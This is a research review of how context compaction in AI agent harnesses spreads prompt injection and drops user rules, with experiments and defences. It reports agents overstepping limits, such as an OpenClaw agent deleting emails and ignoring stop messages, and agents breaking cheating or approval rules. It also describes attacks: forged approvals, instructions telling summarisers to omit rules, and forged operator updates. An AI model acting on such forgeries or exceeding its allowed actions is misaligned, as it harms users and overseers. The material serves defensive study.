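A false approval does harm only if the agent relies on it. To measure how often that happens, Dabirsiaghi gave the summaries to an agent that could run commands in an isolated container, with a harmless program in place of the attacker's. With pi, the agent ran the program in five of five short sessions, two of five at about 112,000 tokens, and two of five at about 263,000. In long sessions with opencode, Cline and Aider, it did so in one of five. With OpenHands it did so in four of five, probably because OpenHands cuts long messages short, so the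 summariser received only about 63,000 tokens.

The usual range for full windows is therefore 20% to 40%, but it is very rough because each figure comes from only five runs. One success in five is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 70%.

The agent doesn't seem to get better at spotting the forgery in long sessions. It acted on a real approval from the user exactly as often as on the forged one, in five of five runs in a session of about 26,000 tokens and two of five at 263,000. More likely, the approval becomes less prominent when the summary has more to cover. Summaries tend to describe the end of a session in more detail, and when Dabirsiaghi moved the approval to the end of a long session, the agent acted on it in four of five runs.

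Although the summary prompts and the code that flattened the history came from the real harnesses, much of the setup was staged. Dabirsiaghi wrote the conversations, called the summariser directly and built a simple agent that, like pi, ran every command without asking permission. Codex blocks network access by default for the commands it runs, so it would have stopped this particular program even if the model had chosen to run it. The rates measure the model's decisions, and the risk in a real product also depends on the controls around the model.

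A smaller experiment used the real pi program from start to finish. In one session, the agent fetched a setup guide containing the forged line, inspected the script that the guide recommended, and refused to run it. The summary included the agent's concerns about the script, but also a statement that the user had now approved it. The agent ran the script two seconds after the user asked what was next. In a matching session without the forged line, the summary included an instruction not to run the script until someone had verified it, and the agent asked for approval.

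The full attack worked in three of six such sessions. In five clean sessions, the agent never ran the script after compaction. Dabirsiaghi excluded a sixth clean session because the agent had run the script before compaction, without any false approval. The sample is too small to settle much by itself, since all three successes would fall in the attacked group about 12% of the time even if the forged line made no difference.

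The result also depended on what the user said after compaction. Replying "ok" led to no executions in three sessions, while a more urgent message led to executions both with and without the forged line. The 50% and 0% rates come from sessions in which the user asked a neutral question, which separated the two groups most clearly. The short session also favoured the attack, as did the project's tests, which could not pass without the script. The experiment shows that the whole sequence can happen in a real product, but the 50% rate is not an estimate of how often it would.

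An agent's earlier refusal can protect it if the summary keeps that refusal. Dabirsiaghi tested this with transcripts that contained a detailed, scripted refusal. In 30 runs with a forged approval, the summary attributed the approval to the user in 27, but the agent ran the program in only one. Some of these transcripts also included forged claims that the agent had already verified the script. Summaries sometimes rejected those claims because they conflicted with the tool results. A summariser can't check an approval in a similar way, because the only evidence for it is that the user said so.

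The severity of the potential harm also affected the outcome. In live testing, the agent never ran a program that would steal passwords or keys, even when it concluded that the user had approved it. All the execution tests used OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5 refused to summarise 10 of 18 hostile transcripts, which stopped those attacks before the agent could act.

A forged restriction may be easier to exploit than a forged permission, because obeying it looks harmless. Dabirsiaghi planted a false instruction to leave one folder alone, then assigned a task that required changing a file in it. The agent's plan avoided the file in 92% of cases, compared with 98% when the user had really given the instruction and 6% when nobody had. An attacker could use the same method to make a code-reviewing agent skip a file with a hidden flaw. However, the test covered only plans, and some of the histories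 used a format that the real harness doesn't use.

### Protecting the record of who said what

Asking the summarising model to be careful helps only a little. Gemini CLI's summary prompt includes a rule against following instructions found in the history, but a model can decline to follow an instruction and still record it as something the user said. On flattened histories, the rule prevented about 13% of misattributions with Claude and 25% with GPT. It reduced the misattribution rate from 28% to 3% for text without a forged label, but only from 79% to 69% for text with one.

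Ordinary code can check the summary, because the harness still has the user's messages. The code compares each statement attributed to the user with both those messages and the untrusted text. If the statement is closer to the untrusted text, the harness keeps it but no longer attributes it to the user. In Dabirsiaghi's tests, the recommended setting caught 77% of misattributions but also removed the attribution from 2% of legitimate statements. A stricter setting raised those figures to 82% and 9%. Requiring an exact match with the user's messages doesn't work, because good summaries paraphrase. That check rejected at least 72% of legitimate content.

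The legitimate statements came from only four sessions, and none of the attacks was designed to defeat the check. An attacker who could guess how the user phrases things would probably do better. In the invoice example, a forged approval that repeated the user's words about the invoice might look more like the real request than like the rest of the supplier's page.

Escaping the labels addresses the cause more directly. Before joining the messages, the harness changes anything in a tool result that looks like one of its own labels, so the text can't pass as the start of a new message. This prevents exact forgeries, but Dabirsiaghi didn't test it and inferred its benefit from the results without labels. In those results, the misattribution rate was 6% with pi's prompt and 28% with Gemini CLI's, neither of which has a rule against injection, and 3% or less with prompts that have one. The rates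 with escaping could be higher, because an escaped label still resembles a label, and altered markers still worked in ChatInject.

Keeping the roles typed worked best, with no misattributions in 60 summaries. Work on role confusion would suggest a worse result, since the models still had to respect the role labels. One possible reason is that the forged line imitated a plain-text label rather than the markers in the model's own template. A forgery that copied those markers, as ChatInject does, might succeed more often against these harnesses.

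A harness that inserts the finished summary as a user message gives everything in it the user's authority, including text that came from a web page. Dabirsiaghi recommends giving the summary its own role, or at least marking where it begins and ends. Codex introduces its summary with a note that another language model wrote it, according to Yang and colleagues' copy of the prompt. Both changes are consistent with the comparison by Fei and colleagues, in which more attacks succeeded when the summary arrived as a user message than as a tool result.

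## How a summary can drop the rules an agent was following

A summary can also do damage by leaving something out, even without an attacker. In the invoice example, the 60-word summary omitted the user's standing rule to ask before paying any unfamiliar account. An agent working from that summary can still identify the invoice to pay, but its context contains no instruction to ask first.

Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, reported an accident of this kind in February 2026. Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until told to. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait, according to Yue's post, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent began deleting old emails and ignored repeated messages telling it to stop. Yue had to end the program on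 the computer running it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had earlier deleted instructions that told the agent to be proactive, and may have missed one. Losing the instruction during compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later messages.

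*Lost in Context Compaction* describes an experiment based on the accident. An agent running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox under a similar instruction, and the harness compacted the history at 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, without authorising any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails afterwards in 30. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

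Restating the instruction right after compaction lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One reason some sessions still had deletions may be that a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a job of deleting promotional emails and spam, and restating the instruction leaves that description in the agent's context.

### How often summaries keep standing rules

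To measure the loss more widely, the same researchers wrote 15 rules on matters such as what the agent may do, what it may reveal and how it should write. They put one rule at a time in the first user message of a long history, usually about 100,000 tokens, and shortened the history with various compaction methods. On average, the methods kept 17% of the rules.

That average covers very different methods. One kept only the last five turns, so it almost always lost a rule from the first turn. GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98% of the rules, depending on the history and the summary prompt. The hardest histories were chats, each stitched together from about 128 separate conversations. A summariser might reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as out of date, although the rule explicitly applied to the rest of the session. Stitching isn't the only cause, because gpt-oss-120b kept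 only 8.4% of the rules when it summarised unstitched research sessions that it had generated itself.

The researchers also tested 126 rules that people had written in real software bug reports and requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of them.

Salle and colleagues found much better retention in real coding sessions with Claude Code. Its summaries kept 81% of the 269 constraints that users had stated, or about 75% according to a second, stricter judge. Retention was probably better partly because Claude Code used stronger models. It was also better because over a third of the constraints described features to build, and summaries lost only 6.2% of those, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could touch. The rules that matter most for security are mostly of the last two kinds, so the 81% figure overstates how many of them survive.

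*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that summaries can drop prohibitions because people naturally describe progress in terms of what is finished and what comes next. A prohibition is neither, so a summary can still read as a complete account of the task without it.

Asking the summariser to keep constraints doesn't solve this. Salle and colleagues did so in their software-building tasks, where the user's first message stated three rules against cheating. The first summary still omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and by the tenth compaction the average was 1.93. A lost rule is unlikely to return, because each new summary builds on the previous one.

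Part of that rise probably reflects which models produced the late summaries. At the lowest compaction threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted more than five times as often as Claude Opus 4.6, so it supplied a larger share of them. It also omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Users can make a rule only a little more likely to survive summarisation by wording it more forcefully. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, marking a rule as important raised its survival rate from 24% to 38% with one summariser.

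### From a missing rule to a forbidden action

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested what agents do after compaction. Each of the nine tasks begins with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work follows until the history is long enough to compact. Then the user makes a request that would break the rule. Ordinary code checks the agent's tool call for a violation, for example an outside address on an email.

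Chen ran each task three times with seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. These are the violation rates for three of the conditions:

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full history | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
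| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Most of these requests are ordinary, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer, and models that had never seen the rule often carried them out (first column). After compaction, many agents were in roughly the same position, which helps explain the last column. Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek had 16 violations in 27 runs after compaction and 10 in 27 with no rule, but that difference could be chance.

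For five of the models, Chen also had a language model judge whether each compacted history still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 histories where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. These numbers include both ordinary histories and ones with attacks on the summariser.

A smaller test on GLM-5.1 provides more direct evidence that omitting a rule from a summary causes the agent to break it. The agent never broke the rule with the full 5,900-token history. It broke the rule 60% of the time with a summary that omitted it, and never after Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Agents can also follow a rule less reliably while it is still visible in a long context, as Gamage found, but that doesn't explain this result.

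Ying and colleagues ran a similar comparison with five other models on simulated workplace tasks. In one task, the agent could prepare to restore an earlier version of a company's software but had to wait for the release owner's approval before restoring it. Agents never overstepped their authority when they had the full history or a summary that kept the rules. When the summary omitted the rules, they overstepped it in 87 of 100 runs.

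The researchers deliberately left the rules out of those summaries, so the 87% measures the effect of losing a rule, not how often summarizing drops one. It also comes from four kinds of task chosen because they had produced many violations. Across all ten kinds in that part of the study, the rate was 62%. In a separate experiment, agents still overstepped in 9% of runs where the rules were in the context and a forbidden action was available.

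### The summariser and the length of the summary

Many harnesses let one model write the summary and another act on it. Chen tried every combination of three models on the five company-specific rules, with 15 runs for each combination:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

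GLM's good record came mainly from its summaries. As an agent, it broke the rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. The choice of agent also mattered, though less than the choice of summariser. Given the same DeepSeek summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules almost three times as often as Claude, so Chen's conclusion that the violation rate depends on the summariser and not on the agent is too strong. Still, an operator who switches to a cheaper model just for summaries could make a well-behaved agent much less reliable.

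Shorter summaries also lose more rules. As Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. The main experiment also used a tight limit, so its 30% figure may overstate the risk for short sessions with longer summaries. But the summariser has much more to cover in real sessions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, some summaries of 10,000-token histories kept about 90% of the rules, but retention fell as the histories grew to 100,000 tokens and the summaries stayed about the same length.

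Repeated compaction makes the problem worse. In Chen's test, the violation rate rose from zero with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. Four rounds resemble a long working session more closely than one round does.

Chen found the same fault in published software for building agents. With the summarising component of LangMem, a memory library, DeepSeek broke the rules in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%. With a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages, DeepSeek broke them every time. In a comparison of compaction strategies, one simple method prevented violations by keeping the oldest message as well as the newest ones, but it would not help with a rule that the user adds halfway through the conversation.

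### Company rules and general safety norms

Compaction mostly affected company-specific rules. Violations of these rose by 50 percentage points on average, with the largest increases for a rule to write emails only in English (67 points) and the ban on outside recipients (62). Violations of general safety norms rose by only 6 points on average, and there was no increase in disclosing a customer's social security number or switching off security logs.

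Developers train models to refuse obviously harmful requests, so a model can still refuse them after a summary drops the written rule. Those refusals don't show that summaries preserve safety norms better than other rules. Training doesn't teach a model that a particular company limits purchases to $100, so a safety test that includes only obviously harmful requests would miss most of the damage that compaction does.

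Where the operator puts the rule also matters. When Chen placed the same rules in the system message, which the harness did not compact, violations didn't increase. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool.

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found a similar pattern by replaying real agent histories with artificially small space limits. Rules in protected messages always survived, but rules stored as ordinary history disappeared or became weaker as the space shrank, unless the software exceeded its limit. None of the original histories had come close to filling the available space, so the replay doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

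### How often lost rules lead to violations

Some evidence suggests that losing a rule often does no harm. Salle and colleagues checked whether agents broke the anti-cheating rules more often after a summary had omitted them. Agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) where it was missing and 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) where it was present. In the Claude Code sessions, agents broke 7 of 24 lost constraints (29%) that became relevant again, and 26 of 137 (19%) that the summary had kept. Agents broke missing rules more often in both comparisons, as expected, but either difference could be due to chance. Compaction also can't explain most of the cheating by Claude Opus 4.6, since in 10 of the 12 runs where it broke a rule, it had already done so before the first summary.

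Santos-Grueiro reports no attempts at a forbidden action in 90 test runs, but the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of them. With no attempts in 20 runs, the true rate when the rule is missing or damaged could still be as high as 14%. The tool descriptions also hinted at the rule in every run.

These results are compatible with the high rates that Chen and Ying and colleagues found, because their experiments gave every agent an opportunity to break the rule. In ordinary work that opportunity may never come, and half of the lost constraints in the Claude Code sessions did not become relevant again. The danger is greatest for rules about rare but serious actions, such as paying a new account, because an agent can work for weeks without such a rule before anyone notices it is gone.

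### Outside content that steers the summariser

Prompt injection usually adds an instruction, but an attacker can also try to make the summariser omit a rule. The attacker can plant an instruction to leave the rule out, or plant so much text that a short summary has no room for it. If the rule is dropped, a later request from the unsuspecting user may be enough to make the agent break it.

In Chen's main experiment, neither attack raised the overall violation rate, which was 30% with ordinary compaction, 28% with a planted instruction and 26% with bulk text. But the attacks did affect models that otherwise rarely or never broke the rules. The planted instruction raised GLM's rate from zero to 22%, and the bulk text raised Gemini's from 4% to 19%.

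Chen then tried several wordings of the instruction to the summariser on the company-specific rules and reported the best one for each model. The violation rate reached 100% with DeepSeek, 85% with GLM and 65% with Claude. The test covered only three of the seven models, though Chen says the attack defeats every model. Much of the effect came from the long document around the instruction, which produced rates of 85%, 40% and 40% even without the instruction. Choosing the best wording after seeing the results also makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it would be on new tasks.

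### Pinning rules outside the summary

Pinning is a simple remedy. The harness stores the rule separately, leaves it out of compaction, and puts an exact copy back into the context after every summary. In Chen's main experiment, this reduced violations to zero for all seven models, with and without the attacks. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

Pinning the rules did not make the agents too cautious, either. Chen gave three models requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company. The models completed 99% of these with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history. A prompt that marked outside content as untrusted left the violation rate above 40%, because it couldn't restore a rule the summary had dropped.

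However, the harness first has to find the rules, and Chen's method works only for rules it can quote. *Lost in Context Compaction* describes a small model that reads each user message as it arrives and copies any standing rule into a list, which the harness adds to the summary. This kept 90% to 95% of the rules. In the chat histories, a summary prompt written specifically to preserve rules kept less than 40% of them. With the list added, another model followed the rules in 93% to 96% of test questions, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing because each question had two possible answers.

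Reading only the user's messages keeps text from web pages off the list of rules, but it misses rules in a policy document or memory file. If the model also read those sources, an attacker could plant a rule that the harness would restore after every compaction. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend collecting the rules from trusted messages before any outside content enters the context. After each compaction, a model checks whether the summary still contains every rule. If one is missing, ordinary code either blocks the summary or repairs it.

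Pinned rules also need enough space. When Santos-Grueiro made the rules too long for the space reserved for them, simple pinning silently left some out in 25 of 48 cases and let the agent carry on. Checking beforehand that all the relevant rules fit, and stopping if they didn't, eliminated the silent omissions. But the agent then couldn't proceed in those 25 cases until someone shortened the rules or provided more space.

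### Forged updates to pinned rules

An attacker who can't remove a pinned rule can still claim that it no longer applies. Chen tested this with a message that imitated an update from the operator, placed in the recent part of the history that compaction had not touched. The violation rate rose from zero to 17%. Chen then added a statement to the pin that the rule came from the operator and that nothing in the conversation or in a tool result could override it, but the rate was still 10%. With 60 runs per condition, that is 6 violations instead of 10, so the improvement is uncertain.

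Stronger wording can't fully solve this, because the statement protecting the rule and the forged update are both only text in the context. The model has to choose which one to follow, and a good forgery reads just like a message from the operator. The model also can't ignore every update, because operators sometimes change their rules.

The authority to change a rule therefore has to come from outside the text that the model reads. For example, an operator could log in and edit the rule on a settings page, and the harness would then update the pinned copy. A message in the conversation could not change the stored rule, however official it looked. Santos-Grueiro likewise recommends that a document presented as policy remain untrusted data unless the harness has established that it came from someone entitled to set policy.

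The agent might still believe the forged message, so the harness also has to enforce the stored rule when the agent acts. In the invoice example, the harness could keep a list of accounts that the company has already paid. If the agent tried to pay the account ending 9035, ordinary code would find that the account was not on the list and hold the payment until the user approved it on a separate screen. This check would work even if the summary had lost the rule.

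Such checks suit rules about recipients, amounts and accounts, but they are harder to write for a rule such as "don't change anything outside the scope of this task", which takes judgement to apply. Many rules that could have a check don't seem to have one yet. Shah and Kathrotia cite research on the instruction files that agents load, in which 84% to 96% of the security rules in those files had no matching control in the harness.

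## Keeping only typed fields: structured state and isolated reading of tool results

Structured state keeps out an attacker's sentence only if none of its fields accepts free text. But tool results mostly arrive as free text, so something, usually a language model, still has to read any hostile text in them to fill in the fields.

Several designs have a separate model with little power of its own read each tool result as it arrives, and let only that model's answers into the main agent's context. A harness that converts the history into fields only at compaction does so after the agent has already worked from the raw text for many steps.

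### How AgentSys reads a tool result

AgentSys, the defence by Wen and colleagues, has a main agent, which knows the user's request and decides what to do, and short-lived workers, which read what the tools return. One tool call works like this:

1. The main agent chooses a tool and declares the fields it wants back, with a type for each, such as a name and an email address that are both text. It hasn't seen the result yet, so hostile text in the result can't persuade it to ask for more.
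2. The tool runs, and the harness gives the raw result to a new worker. The worker also gets the list of fields and a short record of earlier tool calls, but not the user's request or the conversation.
3. The worker extracts the values and returns them as a JSON object, a standard text format for named values. If it can't, it returns one of a fixed set of error objects.
4. Ordinary code tries to parse the object. If that works, the harness adds the object to the main agent's context and discards the worker's context, including the raw text.

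A worker may need more tools to fill in its fields, and each of those calls gets its own worker. Before a worker makes a call with outside effects, such as sending an email, a validator model checks the call against the user's request. The validator never receives raw tool results. If it rejects the call, a sanitizer model strips the raw text of anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again, up to a fixed number of tries.

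This leaves two gaps. The validator sees the arguments of earlier calls, and a worker that has read hostile text may have written some of those arguments. The validator also doesn't check the main agent's calls, so if a hostile sentence reaches the main agent, only that agent's judgement can keep it from acting on the sentence.

The check in step 4 is also weaker than described. Wen and colleagues call the returned values "schema-validated", but their code accepts any object that parses as JSON. The list of fields is only a "best-effort interface contract" that guides the worker, so an object can pass with an extra field or with a sentence where a number belongs. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) describes a phishing detector whose output has to pass a full schema check, covering required fields, types, permitted values and unexpected fields. AgentSys could add the same check with little computation,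 because the check needs no model.

Suppose the invoice assistant runs on AgentSys and opens Tarn Paper's web page to look up delivery times. The main agent declares one text field for them. If the worker works as intended, it returns the delivery times, and the attacker's sentence is discarded with the worker's context. If the worker follows that sentence instead, it might copy it into the delivery-times field or add a new field for a payment account, and either object would pass the check. And if the main agent had asked for the supplier's current account number, even a worker that followed its instructions correctly might return 9035.

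### AgentSys on AgentDojo

Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, then removed parts of it to see what each contributed.

| Version | Attack success rate | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.66% | 63.54% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% |
| Isolated workers only | 2.19% | 56.10% |
| Validator and sanitizer, no isolation | 8.62% | 62.49% |
| Isolated workers and validator, no sanitizer | 1.54% | 57.66% |
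| Isolated workers, every result sanitized | 0.18% | 50.85% |

Isolation alone prevented about 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 72% for the validator and sanitizer without it. This fits the earlier finding that hostile text was more effective the earlier it entered the transcript. But isolation also keeps the main agent from seeing the text when it makes its next decision, so the result doesn't show how much of the protection comes from that and how much from keeping the text out of the history.

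The drop in benign utility with isolation alone is harder to explain. When there is no attack, a validator can only interfere with the task, so removing it should not lower utility. The gap between 64.36% and 56.10% is about eight of the 97 tasks, and Wen and colleagues give no margins of error, so some of it may be due to chance.

With this model, AgentSys completed nearly as many benign tasks as the undefended agent, 64 compared with 66. It did better in Slack and travel but completed only 27 of the 40 office tasks, down from 33. The reported overall figures show a slight improvement in benign utility because they give equal weight to the four settings, which have between 16 and 40 tasks each.

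The undefended agent and AgentSys also seem to have been tested on different versions of the benchmark. For GPT-4o-mini, the published attack percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases only if the undefended agent faced 240 office-work attacks and AgentSys faced 560. The case counts match in the other three settings, where the effect is just as clear. Attack success fell from 34% to 3% in banking, from 57% to zero in Slack and from 14% to zero in travel. Across all four settings, six of 949 attacks got past AgentSys, four of them in banking.

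Wen and colleagues then attacked the returned object directly. A handwritten attack, which told the worker to add an entry to whatever object it was building, raised the success rate from 0.78% to 1.43%. PAIR, an automated method in which a model repeatedly rewrites failed attacks, raised it to 2.06%. PAIR's success rate in banking, the most relevant figure for an agent that pays invoices, was 6.94% (10 of 144 cases). A full schema check would have rejected any added entry, so some of these successes were probably avoidable. An attacker could still use a text field that the main agent had requested, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge as a remaining weakness.

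The same defence helped stronger models too, with the benchmark's standard attack:

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, AgentSys | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, AgentSys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.68% | 2.54% | 70.86% | 76.68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.90% | 4.08% | 74.49% | 72.68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.84% | 1.15% | 86.31% | 84.12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.79% | 0.28% | 84.75% | 74.87% |

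With GPT-5.1, the newest of these models and now a year old, AgentSys reduced successful attacks from 18 to 2, but the number of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 82 to 72 of 97. As models get better at resisting a standard attack, isolation has fewer attacks left to prevent, while the agent still loses whatever the workers leave out. Ten extra failures may be acceptable for an agent that moves money, but may not be for one that drafts replies.

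With GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys also used about four times as many tokens on the benchmark as the undefended agent (3.25 million compared with 0.82 million). The ratio might be lower in long sessions, because an undefended agent rereads every raw result at every step, while AgentSys's main agent rereads only short objects. AgentDojo's tasks are too short to test this.

### Asking a model to enforce the format

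A harness can get part of this protection with prompts alone. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) prompt the model to state what data it expects from a tool, in what format, and within what limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. A model then extracts only the data that fits. Most injected instructions don't look like a date or an email address, so this step leaves them out.

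Keeping only typed fields doesn't work for a request such as summarising an email, where the expected data is the whole text. For these requests, Yu and colleagues add a check in which a model is given the text. If the model tries to call a tool, it has to delete whatever prompted the call.

With both steps, AgentDojo's strongest attack succeeded in at most 0.53% of cases on three open models, down from between 22% and 30%. But benign utility fell far more than with AgentSys, from 62% to 48% with gpt-oss-120b, from 49% to 29% with Llama 3.1 70B, and from 84% to 45% with Qwen3 32B. Extraction alone preserved more utility, including 64% with Qwen3, but was less secure, with the strongest attack succeeding in 4.53% of cases on gpt-oss-120b, for example.

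(Yu and colleagues' headline averages look better than these figures, for every defence and for none, because they count the runs without an attack as a success rate of 0%.)

### Fields that cannot hold a sentence

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) have a quarantined agent read the untrusted material. It may send the main agent only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. The harness enforces these types with the structured-output feature that most model providers offer. Even if an attacker misleads the quarantined agent, it cannot send free text to the main agent.

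Three agents use this design. A shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review and uses the medians. A calendar agent receives a list of time slots. A bug-fixing agent receives a bug category, line numbers, and the position of each suspicious file in a numbered list. The shopping and calendar agents ran on GPT-4o and the bug-fixing agent on GPT-5.2.

| Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, typed fields | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, typed fields |
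|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

Each test used one fixed attack, but the zero success rates would hold for any attack that needs to deliver an instruction, because the typed fields can't carry one. The tests measure how much this restriction reduces the agent's usefulness. The reduction was negligible for the calendar task, because a list of times contains nearly everything the agent needs from an email about a meeting. But the useful part of a bug report is often its explanation of what goes wrong, which a file number and line range leave out.

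Jacob and colleagues recovered some of that loss by splitting the work between a planner and a judge. The planner never sees the report and writes three possible repair plans from the typed fields. The judge reads the report and picks the best plan, but can return only its number. An injection in the report can therefore trick the judge into picking a bad plan, but not into writing a new one. Even with this design, the agent fixed a third fewer bugs, and designing the fields took considerable trial and error.

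Text that the agent doesn't need to read can be kept out of its context. In the calendar design, the meeting description goes into an opaque variable, which the harness copies into the calendar entry without showing it to the main agent. The invoice assistant could likewise show Tarn Paper's holiday announcement on the user's screen without adding it to its own context.

### Planning before reading

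CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes the agent's plan before any untrusted text arrives. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a second model extracts it into a variable, and the planning model never receives the contents. Untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out, it can't add a new one.

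For the invoice, the program might read the file, extract the amount and the account, check the delivery record, ask the user to approve, and pay. Text on the supplier's website could not add a second payment. But the account variable could still contain the thief's account number, and the program would then pay the thief. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and ordinary code checks those labels before each tool call. For example, a policy could require that the payee's account never come from a web page.

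Reports of how much utility CaMeL loses vary widely. No attack succeeded in either of two sets of AgentDojo results, but benign utility was 53.60% in CaMeL's published figures for GPT-4o, which Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, and 29.97% when Wen and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o-mini. Wen and colleagues attribute the loss to rigid execution paths. A weaker model is probably also worse at writing a correct program in advance, so their figure shouldn't be taken as typical of CaMeL. Even 53.60% is well below the 83% of tasks that Bhagwatkar and colleagues' undefended GPT-4o agent completed. AgentSys completed 77% with the same model, though it let 2.54% of attacks through. CaMeL also used more tokens than any other defence in Wen and colleagues' comparison, at 6.09 million.

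Some tasks are impossible under this design, no matter which model is used. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes the general case, in which the steps of the task are written in untrusted data. For example, if a user tells an agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, a planner that can't read the file can't plan the steps.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the agent plan one step at a time but hides untrusted values in variables. A policy can then set different rules for different parts of a single call. When the agent sends a message, for example, the policy can require the recipient to come from a trusted source while allowing the text to come from a web search.

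FIDES needed its policy checks as well as hidden text, because the agent could still choose to open a variable and read it. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without the checks, and none against FIDES with them. The checks also reduced the number of banking tasks completed, since many of those tasks involve reading a file and doing what it says. The ordinary agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks without the policy and 37.5% with it, while FIDES with the policy completed 52.5%.

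This trade-off remains. *Environment Steering* (2026) cites recent evaluations in which defences of this general kind either left substantial risk or lost utility on complex, changing tasks.

### Whether the benchmarks are hard enough

Attack success rates below 1% are good evidence for a defence only if the attacks are strong. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the attacks against a much simpler defence than those above, with no schema, isolated workers or policy. Their sanitizer is a single prompt that tells a model to rewrite each tool result without any injected instructions. With GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 0%.

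They then attacked the sanitizer in three stages, using AgentDojo's Slack tasks and moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. The benchmark's own attack never worked. Templates that disguised the instruction as trustworthy background data succeeded in 12.5% of cases. A model with information about the defence, which refined its attack over ten rounds, succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. PromptArmor, a detector that also does very well on the standard benchmark, let through 75.5%.

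So a near-zero score on AgentDojo doesn't show that a defense will hold against a determined attacker, since a prompt that fails 30% of the time against one can score just as well. AgentSys may do better than that prompt, because its main agent never sees the raw text, and PAIR, which also adapts to failure, succeeded only 0.95% of the time on the Slack tasks. But the developers ran the PAIR test themselves on one small model, and the 0.78% figure doesn't rule out a much higher rate against a determined attacker. For the designs that exclude free text, the argument from types is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the benchmark.

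AgentDojo also has scoring problems, though these affect utility more than attack success. Some attacks overwrite information that the task needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it resists the injection. Some tasks count as failures if the agent sends an extra message along with the right one. Fixing such cases raised an undefended GPT-4o agent's utility under attack from 61% to 72%, while the attack success rate stayed at about 34%.

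Benchmarks can also make the opposite mistake and count a failed attack as a success. In a test of a different defence, *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports one attack that was scored as successful even though the agent had booked the correct hotel. The agent had also quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel, and the benchmark checked only for the name. AgentSys's result is based on six cases, so one or two errors like this would change it noticeably.

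AgentSys's other main result, a 4.25% attack success rate on Agent Security Bench, is weaker evidence. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that this benchmark adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent didn't choose them, then counts any use of them as a successful attack. When they let an undefended agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. They recommend that researchers stop using the benchmark's numbers to assess security.

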